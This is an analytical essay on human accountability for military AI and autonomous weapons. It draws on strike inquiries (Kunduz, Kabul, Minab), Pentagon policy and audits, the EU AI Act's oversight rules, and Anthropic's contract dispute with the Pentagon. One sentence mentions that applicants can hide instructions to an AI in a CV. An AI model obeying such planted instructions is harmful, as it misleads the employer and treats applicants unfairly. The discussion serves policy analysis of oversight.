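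Finally, somebody must decide what to do about the people involved. Correction, such as a new target profile or better training, is enough when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error. Discipline, such as a reprimand or the loss of a command, suits a person who ignored an order or took too little care. Prosecution generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime. The commander may have been reckless if she knew the airfield was inside the boundary and launched anyway, but she was probably only negligent if she forgot to check the map.

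An armed force will usually want to correct the weapon, whatever else it does. The risk is that it does nothing else, because everyone involved can agree to a software fix.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American inquiries into strikes that people decided on give an idea of what to expect.

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had meant to attack a building that the Taliban had seized. According to the redacted report that US Central Command released in April 2016, the aircraft had taken off early, without a normal briefing or a list of protected sites. After the aircraft moved to avoid a missile, the target coordinates pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the target's description and chose the hospital.

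Other people could have stopped the attack. The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing, but nobody there recognised them, although the hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list. Staff from the charity telephoned during the attack, but the message reached the crew too late.

The investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Central Command announced action against sixteen people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and reprimands to removal from command, and none of the sixteen faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who headed the command, said that nobody had attacked the hospital intentionally and that the term "war crime" is usually reserved for intentional acts. Médecins Sans Frontières thought the punishments were out of proportion to the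 deaths and asked for an independent inquiry, which never took place.

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours because they believed he was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law. He could see a child near the target in the video about two minutes before the strike, but he thought people watching in real time could easily have missed the child.

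Said left decisions about discipline to the commanders. They recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice that December. The Pentagon's spokesman blamed a breakdown in procedures, not negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

The Kunduz investigators found that specific people had broken specific rules, while the official explanation for the Kabul strike was a faulty process. That difference probably explains the disciplinary results better than the number of deaths does. It is hard to discipline anyone for a strike once an inquiry has attributed it to the process, even when everyone who took part is known.

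### If a weapon had chosen the target

Some of the technical work of investigating the Kunduz hospital strike would have been easier if an autonomous weapon had carried it out. The weapon's log would not fade as an aircrew's memory does, and engineers could run its software many times on the same signal to see whether it made the same choice, a test that was impossible with the crew.

But investigators could ask the crew why they had picked that building, and they learned a lot from the answer. A munition's log might contain only a match score of 0.94. Engineers could find out which features of the signal raised the score, but they could not tell from that whether anyone had been careless.

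Finding someone to discipline would also be harder. If an autonomous munition had replaced the aircrew in the Kunduz case, the remaining people would be those who launched it without a full briefing and the headquarters staff who missed the coordinates, if the munition sent any. Their mistakes would look smaller without the crew's decision to fire. An inquiry would have to treat the launch as the decisive act and ask whether the commander could have foreseen a strike on a hospital within the limits she set.

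### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. By that count, 73 of the pupils killed were boys, although many early reports called the site a girls' school. Early Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

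There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon chose the school in Iran. The missiles were Tomahawks and the site was on a target list, but The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) noted that it was unclear who had signed off on the strike.

It is well established that American forces carried out the attack, though the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry reached that conclusion in March, according to several news organisations. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to attribute the strike to the United States. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the mission also concluded that the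 school building was the intended point of impact, a conclusion that rules out a stray missile.

The accounts of outdated data come mostly from unnamed officials, but they are fairly consistent. The school's grounds had belonged to a neighbouring naval base until about 2015. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), commercial satellite images show that the school was apparently separate from the base by 2017. An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system unconnected to the main targeting database, so the site kept its military label.

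The UN mission gave a different account of the intelligence. It said the United States had relied on inadequately verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, since an old label and a new report may have reinforced each other, but the Pentagon has published nothing that settles the question.

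The claims about AI are the least certain. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told reporters that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare targets. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. NOTUS relayed reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped orchestrate the first day's thousand attacks, but offered no evidence that Claude helped choose the school.

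Software might also have caught the error. The school was clearly labelled on online maps, and targeting experts told Bloomberg News that an automated check against such maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Los Angeles Times reported that, since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because American forces had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. No American inquiry is known to have gone that far. Votel's reasoning after Kunduz would probably have led to the opposite conclusion, since nobody has shown that anyone meant to attack a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court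 would apply, and no court has convicted anyone.

### An unpublished report

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation, and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News. The investigation is only partly independent, because Central Command, which carried out the strike, appointed the general.

By October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff they intended to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the conclusions remained unpublished. No discipline or charges were known to have been announced by early December.

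The House's defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the final report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon could postpone this deadline by not declaring the report final. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

Families have sued the United States in Iran for compensation, and a court there held the first hearing in the case on 24 November. A judgment might establish a public record, though the American government is unlikely to cooperate or pay.

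Even a published investigation can leave questions open. The Army's inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait runs to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them blank. *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the inquiry's conclusion that "every effort" had been made to protect the soldiers conflicts with some sworn statements from soldiers. The readable parts recommend commendations but no discipline. If an armed force investigates the deaths of its own soldiers this way, foreign victims have little reason to expect a better investigation.

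### When everyone has done their own job

The officials who described the Minab inquiry blamed an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. The analyst could say that he recorded the changes he saw. The targeting staff could say that they worked from the approved database, and Palantir could say that the government was responsible for its contents. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, but such a review was customary rather than required, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. It is not yet known whether investigators accept any of these answers, though they could all be true at once.

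An autonomous weapon would make this outcome more likely. In the airfield case, the testers might have measured the munition's error rate correctly in the desert, and the reviewing lawyers might have approved it for areas without civil radars. An intelligence officer might have supplied a clearly dated map that was accurate before the airfield installed its radar. The commander might have followed the legal advice she received, and the operator might have loaded what she ordered. All of them could have met the duties in their job descriptions. Nobody decided to attack that radar, whereas at Minab somebody had approved the building as a target.

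Naming more people will not close the gap between their jobs. Somebody has to be responsible for checking that the map is recent enough for the mission and that the test conditions resemble the coast. The commander is the natural choice because she is the last person who can consider these facts together before launch. But if she had ten minutes and no access to the test report, disciplining her would only punish the most convenient person, and the inquiry should turn to the superior who organised the work that way.

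Investigators find it harder to examine decisions made that high up. At Minab, the relevant decisions include compressing the planning and cutting the civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent. Hegseth made those cuts, and the general investigating the strike works in his department. In March, NPR, as relayed by The Week, described planned interviews with people ranging from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. It did not mention the people who had decided how many staff would be left to check targets.

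## Do the principles bind anyone? Criticisms and replies

The civilian-harm review that might have caught the mistake at Minab was customary rather than required, so nobody broke a rule by leaving it out. Critics find a similar weakness in most promises of human responsibility. The promises are hard to break, and a government that breaks one faces few consequences. The critics' complaints concern vagueness, circularity, enforcement and secrecy. Each complaint has a reasonable reply, but some replies are much better than others.

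### Vagueness

Klare (2023) noted in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, an article for the Arms Control Association, that the Pentagon left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined in both 2012 and 2023. Officials could still point to the phrase when they insisted that the United States was not building "killer robots".

The complaint is serious because a standard has to exclude something. If the department designs a munition and then decides how much human judgment is appropriate for it, the munition will always pass. It could meet the standard whether it spent twenty minutes over empty desert or six hours over a port.

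Klare also argued that the 2023 edition of the directive works as a road map to approval, since designers who tick off its requirements can expect permission to field their weapon. He accepted that this edition is stricter in one respect, because it added the department's ethical principles. Any good procedure tells people what they have to do, so the road map is a fault only if the steps are too easy.

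Defenders of the phrase reply that weapons and settings differ too much for a single rule, and that law often works with open standards. For example, a driver must take reasonable care, though no statute lists everything this involves. IHL also relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible". In the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, states defined feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, which is hardly more precise than "appropriate".

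But "reasonable" works as a standard for driving because courts have applied it to many accidents and published their reasons, so a lawyer can usually predict how a new case will go. International courts have done a little of this for international humanitarian law. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

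Nobody outside the Pentagon can consult past decisions to see what "appropriate" means. The department applies the word itself, to weapons it does not discuss, and publishes no reasons. The word would be tolerable if it came with decided cases. Publishing a few anonymised decisions, including at least one refusal, would clarify the standard more than another attempt at a definition.

### Circularity

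Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN expert group on 4 March that there can be no meaningful responsibility or accountability without meaningful human control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had made a further claim in 2007, that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for a machine whose choices she could not control.

Critics argue that it is fair to blame someone for a strike only if she could have foreseen and prevented it. A commander who has sent a munition to fly over a coastal district for six hours may be able to do neither. Her government's declaration that she is responsible gives her no foresight and no power to intervene, so critics conclude that it either changes nothing or identifies her as the person to blame.

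The usual reply is that people have legal duties whatever tool they use. Someone who lights a fire in dry grass on a windy day cannot control it afterwards, but we still blame her for lighting it. Similarly, if the commander knew enough to see the danger and was free to refuse to launch, she had enough control when she made the decision to be fairly held responsible.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover a commander whose superior ordered the mission, or one who never received the test report showing that the munition confuses civil and military radars. In those cases the blame should move to the superior or to whoever withheld the report.

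It also changes what she is responsible for. She answers for a careless launch, so if she took every precaution and the munition still hit the airfield, she may have done nothing wrong. The state might still owe compensation, because the Hague Convention of 1907 makes it responsible for violations by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty of a crime. If there was no violation, the technicians' families may have no claim under IHL, although every text would still describe humans as responsible.

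A government can avoid circular reasoning by making responsibility depend on control. Britain does this by letting duty holders refuse a system they cannot control. Similarly, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the expert group's paragraph on interfaces and training because it saw users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key component of control.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), said that exercising appropriate judgment over military AI requires knowing a system's operating boundaries through development, testing and training. Gaining that knowledge takes people and money. The criticism therefore holds for a declaration with nothing behind it, and for any government that assigns responsibility but does not pay for the training.

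### Enforcement

No inspector verifies that a state keeps its promise of human responsibility, and no penalty follows if it doesn't. The government that issued a national policy can also withdraw it, either openly or by keeping the policy's name and changing its meaning. Since 2021 the Pentagon has used "Responsible AI" as the name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, Hegseth's January strategy memorandum "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

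A government can also keep a rule but weaken the office that checks compliance. The directive still required rigorous weapons testing after Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office in 2025. His order ended the office's contractor support within seven days, Defense News reported. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that the remaining staff took on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

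Defenders reply that a directive binds the armed forces internally and that commanders can punish disobedience. This is partly true. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal law, makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order or general regulation. An operator who sets a search time of two hundred minutes when the order allows twenty could face a court-martial.

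It would be harder to prosecute the commander for launching without "appropriate care", partly because the phrase is vague. The Manual for Courts-Martial warns that regulations that only supply general guidelines may not be enforceable as general regulations under Article 92. Prosecutors could instead charge her with dereliction of duty, which includes negligence, but they would still have to prove what her duty was.

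Internal discipline also applies mainly to subordinates, because nobody inside the department is well placed to punish the officials at the top. If a programme manager avoids the senior review by calling an autonomous munition semi-autonomous, his superiors can punish him, but they may have wanted the weapon quickly too.

The other reply is that IHL already binds everyone, whatever happens to the directive. That is true, and a commander who launches an indiscriminate attack may be guilty of a war crime in any country. But IHL does not require two rounds of senior approval or a certificate that operators have been trained in judgment. Those requirements are most of what the American policy adds, and a government can drop them.

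### What the auditors found

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 gives some evidence of what happens to a promise that nobody enforces. It covers the Responsible AI programme, which is separate from Directive 3000.09. In 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets in a memo, and a year later the department listed 64 lines of effort to put them into practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in an interview carried by KJZZ that people in the department understood the tenets to be important, but that "it's a memo" and not a department instruction.

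The auditors surveyed officials in ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) has the fuller account of the answers:

| Subject of the question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
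| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The four officials in the first row were not necessarily admitting to breaking the tenets, because a project can be well run without a requirement drawn from the tenets, and Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage. The four offices that had identified no operational risks are arguably more worrying than the six that had, because it is hard to imagine a military AI system with no such risks.

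Some of the obstacles were practical, so an official could take the tenets seriously and still be unable to follow them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on a small news site, the Marine Corps respondent told the auditors that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force respondent complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

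The office that is supposed to help had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. Each component was also supposed to have its own Responsible AI lead, but the working council through which components share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said they had run into problems during that gap that collaboration could have eased. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

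GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter that defines roles and sets a meeting schedule, and that it address the office's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had not acted on either by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. The agreement on staffing is less credible, since officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

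GAO's sample of ten projects covered fewer than 3 per cent of those the Pentagon had counted, and GAO warned that it cannot show how common the problems are. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. The survey also does not show how the department treats autonomous weapons in particular, because the tenets cover all military AI and the senior review has firmer rules.

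The sample shows that an AI project may proceed without any requirement based on the tenets, because four did. The officials were describing their own projects and had a reason to give flattering answers, so the unflattering ones are more believable.

Audits sometimes change what the department does. In an earlier case, GAO closed a recommendation on the Pentagon's AI strategy after the department set up a yearly review of whether the strategy needed updating. Other advice has had less effect. The DoD Office of Inspector General found in November 2024 that the Pentagon's AI policy was overdue and that the role of its chief AI office was unclear to the rest of the department. Two years later, ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported that an earlier recommendation to define who does what on AI was still open, and that the auditors had asked Congress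 to consider requiring the department to act on it.

Republican congressman Don Bacon had made much the same complaint at a hearing in May 2025. He said the department had plenty of senior officials in charge but often "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". His criticism bears directly on the department's main promise, that people remain responsible.

Hegseth would probably answer that delay does more harm than disorder. In a speech in January he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some projects, but it is not obvious that lacking a charter and leaving seven posts empty speeds up any of them. The department has argued since 2022 that Responsible AI speeds adoption, because soldiers use systems they trust.

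The audit mostly supports the critics on enforcement. The memo had no enforcer, and the auditors found some activity almost everywhere but full compliance in few places. Directive 3000.09 is stronger because the department's own rules bar a weapon that needs senior approval from entering service without that approval or a waiver. It is much harder to find out whether officials apply those rules strictly.

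### Secrecy

In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that after the directive was reissued in 2023, officials questioned over several months would not say whether any weapon had been through the process. One of them, an expert on autonomy, said at a conference that the reviews had started and that the department was applying the new rigour in practice, but that the details were classified.

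Without published figures, an outsider cannot distinguish a strict review from one that approves everything, or from one that hardly any weapon reaches because programmes find an exemption first. The secrecy also makes the other criticisms harder to answer, since published decisions would help show what "appropriate" means in practice and whether anyone enforces it.

The spokesperson gave no explicit reason for withholding the information. The obvious defence is that an enemy who knows a munition passed the review also knows that it can choose its own targets, and may start building decoys. This justifies silence about particular weapons, but it is a poor reason to withhold totals, and the department disclosed a total of zero in 2019.

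Other bodies have published information of this kind without obvious harm. GAO reported the answers on ten AI projects, including one on target recognition. In 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its governance, training and risk management for AI, although a ministry's report on itself cannot replace an audit.

Congress should now know more than the public, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This partly answers the criticism, since Congress can check the department's decisions without making the reports public. But if an answer is classified, the committees can do little with it except ask more questions, and other governments that want to judge the American promise will not see it.

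### Whether soft rules become hard ones

Supporters of non-binding principles often concede much of this but argue that such principles can help lead to binding rules. Ukraine's delegate relied on this argument when he defended the expert group's paragraph on weapon reviews.

The laws of war offer a good precedent for national rules becoming binding international law. In 1863, during the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln issued a code of conduct for the Union armies, drafted by the law professor Francis Lieber. Like Directive 3000.09, it was an internal order. Delegates from fifteen European states drew on it for a declaration in Brussels in 1874, which their governments never ratified. In 1899 the first Hague peace conference turned much of that declaration into a treaty, including Lieber's ban on poison.

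A more recent case supports the opposite view. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on members to be guided by them. The same method produced the guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which also number eleven. More than a decade later the cyberspace norms are still voluntary. Russia has proposed a treaty on cyberspace and the United States has resisted one, although Russia's position on autonomous weapons might lead one to expect roughly the reverse.

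Lieber's code told officers what not to do, so other armies could copy it. But some of the cyber norms are also specific, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure, so precision alone does not make a norm binding. The main difference seems to be that by 1899 the major military powers wanted a common rule. They do not want one on autonomous weapons, and Türkiye's statement in September was meant to stop anyone from treating the agreed text as new law.

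Binding rules are more likely to come through national law. The Senate committee's defence bill would turn the American standard from a directive into a statute, which doesn't require Russia's agreement. But 14 years after the first directive, Congress has not yet put the standard into law.

### A test for any such principle

A reader who wants to know whether a promise of human responsibility binds anyone can look for five things in it.

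- **A named person.** The text should identify an office, so that on any given day everyone knows who holds it. "Humans" and "states" are too broad.
- **A required act.** It should be possible to describe a breach. Nobody can say what failing to "retain" responsibility would look like, but an unsigned mission order is easy to recognise.
- **A record.** Somebody has to make it at the time, because people who write an account after a bad strike know what it needs to say.
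- **An outside check.** The checker's job and budget should not depend on the people under inspection. GAO answers to Congress. An inspector general is less secure, as Robert Storch found when President Trump dismissed him two months after that critical report on AI policy.
- **A consequence.** The best ones take effect by themselves, such as a rule that a munition stays on the ground until someone has signed for it. Reprimands depend on a superior who is willing to give them.

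The texts do very differently on it:

| Text | Named person | Required act | Record | Outside check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN guiding principle (b) | None | None | None | None | None |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | "Senior officials" of each state's choosing | Ten measures that states "should" take | Auditable methods and documentation | None | Loss of credibility |
| Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets | A lead in each component | 64 lines of effort | A central list of unfinished work | Congressional auditors | None |
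| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Yes, by office | Approval before development and before fielding | Test results and legal reviews | Reports to Congress | No fielding without approval or a waiver |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Responsible AI Senior Officer | A written statement of control for each use | Evidence behind a yearly assurance statement | Only officials in the same ministry | Users withdraw a system that misbehaves |

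A rule for the radar-hunting munition could pass all five parts in a few lines. The brigade commander signs an order before each launch that sets the area, duration and target profile. The unit keeps the order and the loaded settings for ten years. Every year, auditors who report to the legislature compare a sample of orders with the flight records. The munition will not arm without a code issued with the signed order. A commander who exceeds the limits commits a disciplinary offence.

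Such a rule could still be bad, since the brigade commander might approve six hours over the port. But she would have signed it, the auditors could find it, and her superiors would have to explain why they let the limits stand.

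## What carries over to human oversight of general-purpose AI

An army can order a brigade commander to sign for each launch and court-martial her if she refuses. A company that uses AI to sort job applications has less power over its recruiters, because it can dismiss one who approves the software's choices without reading them but can't put him on trial.

The company's software may run on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of work without special training for each. It may also be an agent, a program that uses such a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files and then sending emails. People who write rules for these systems could borrow much from weapons policy, but part of that policy works only inside an armed force.

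### Discipline and defined missions

A military chain of command settles who answers to whom, but it does not cover the weapon's manufacturer. With the recruitment agent, one company may train the model, another build the product and a third use it. Only contracts connect them, and no superior can order all three to agree on who is responsible.

The munition also has a mission with set limits, while the recruiter might ask the same agent to rank applicants and then draft a contract. Testers cannot try every such request in advance, so good performance on one task is weaker evidence of how the agent will perform on the next.

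Some civilian mistakes are easier to undo than military ones. For example, a company can call back an applicant it wrongly rejected. The problem of deception carries over fairly directly. An applicant can hide instructions to an AI model in a CV, much as an enemy can transmit false radar signals.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An autonomous munition is therefore exempt, but if a model is sold to both an army and an employer, the Act still applies to its civilian use.

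The Act's main rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, but Article 14 can apply when somebody builds the model into a system for a high-risk use. A company that repurposes an existing system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of the system's maker.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended to July 2026, requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose those people.

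| Question | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | Commanders and operators | People whom the using organisation assigns |
| With what competence? | Training that the armed service certifies | The necessary competence, training and authority |
| With what power to stop? | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Power to override the output, and a "stop" button or similar procedure |
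| What about automation bias? | No mention | The maker must enable overseers to remain aware of it |
| Is a second person required? | No | Two people must verify a remote biometric identification, with exceptions for police and border work |

Like the American standard, Article 14 mainly governs design, so a recruiter with a well-designed screen may still approve everything on it. But it is stricter about stopping the system. An overseer should be able to halt it "in a safe state", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, whereas the Pentagon can approve a munition that nobody can contact after launch.

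Those last words matter for agents. If the recruiter stops the agent after it has sent half of the rejection letters, he also needs to know which ones it sent.

The duty does not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and the other uses listed in the Act, and is now 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Until the rules apply, there will be little evidence of how well Article 14 works.

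### The Pentagon's rule for AI-written code

The Pentagon has applied its promise of human responsibility to a general-purpose tool. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September, covers code that AI writes for the department. Developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of that code, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026).

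Earlier guidance told all personnel they were accountable for decisions they made with generative AI, DefenseScoop reported. The new instruction adds procedures. For example, if an agent rewrites the part of the munition's software that keeps it inside the mission boundary, developers must treat the new code as "unverified input" and put it through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. A human must also review and approve the change because it affects safety.

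The team has to record the models, versions and significant datasets it used. If the munition later strayed over the airfield, investigators could find out which model wrote the faulty code. MeriTalk also reports that approved AI services for proprietary software must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use.

This does better than most military texts on the five-part test for such promises, because it requires an act and a record. It is weaker on the requirement for a named person, because it makes both a developer and her whole team "fully accountable". A team could fix this by naming one approver for each critical change.

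### Whether review can keep pace

Guidance on Code.mil, a Defense Department site for software developers, warns that generative AI can reduce human accountability for the output, especially when teams work quickly and on a large scale. It cites studies in which the gains from generative AI range from 4 per cent in sustained productivity to 55 per cent in the speed of particular tasks, though faster writing helps little if somebody still has to check the result.

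There are few public figures on how much work this creates for reviewers. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at a US Navy weapons centre, said that teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. The figure is his estimate, not a measurement. If it is right, developers review more than three pieces of code for each one they use.

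Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 20 minutes to check each change. She can check 18 changes a day, and at the Navy's rate about five of them will be good enough to use. If agents send her 60 changes a day, she has six minutes for each.

She is still better off than the operator whose munition strikes unless he objects, because unapproved code can wait. Requiring approval therefore limits the agents' useful output to what people can review. That limit will hold only if managers accept the queue. They could also let automated tests reject the obvious failures, or reserve human review for critical changes, though reserving it depends heavily on who decides what is critical.

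The high rejection rate may even help for now, since people who often find errors tend to stay alert to automation bias. As the models improve and reviewers find fewer errors, the quality of review could decline.

An AI agent that takes actions as it works is like a munition in that some of its actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall an email after an applicant has read it, so a person has to approve the email before the agent sends it.

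### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

So far the user of the AI or a legislature has set the human role. In 2025 a supplier tried to set part of it by contract. Anthropic had always barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

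That autumn the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company thought AI made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

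Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that the department had many other vendors and that none would hold a veto over it. Pentagon officials also maintained that neither of the two uses was permitted anyway, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. If so, Anthropic's terms would have barely restricted the department at the time. But the department's revised targeting doctrine anticipates completely autonomous systems, and it may have wanted to keep that option.

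The department's argument about exceptions was stronger. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander under missile attack could accept that. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as maintaining that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Both accounts could be true, because a general limit affects operations when someone urgently needs an exception.

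Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also applied the label.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute before her. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

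On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). By then the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates.

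Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Unless the ruling changes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work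 its contractors do for it.

### Supplier terms or public rules

Neither court had to rule on whether a supplier should decide what role humans play in using a weapon. The case for letting a supplier decide is that it knows something about how its models fail, as Anthropic does from testing its own. The Pentagon's policies also call for testing AI for its intended use, and a supplier applies much the same idea when it refuses to sell a model for a task the model cannot yet do well.

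But a supplier is accountable to its owners rather than to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Contract terms are also a weak public safeguard, because the supplier may be unable to check whether they are followed, and they offer no protection if the department buys from a competitor without such terms.

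"All lawful uses" is not a satisfactory answer either, because it leaves the human role mostly to a directive that the department can rewrite. It would be better for Congress to define that role in law. The Senate committee's bill would partly do this, though Liang notes that it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other senators' proposals.

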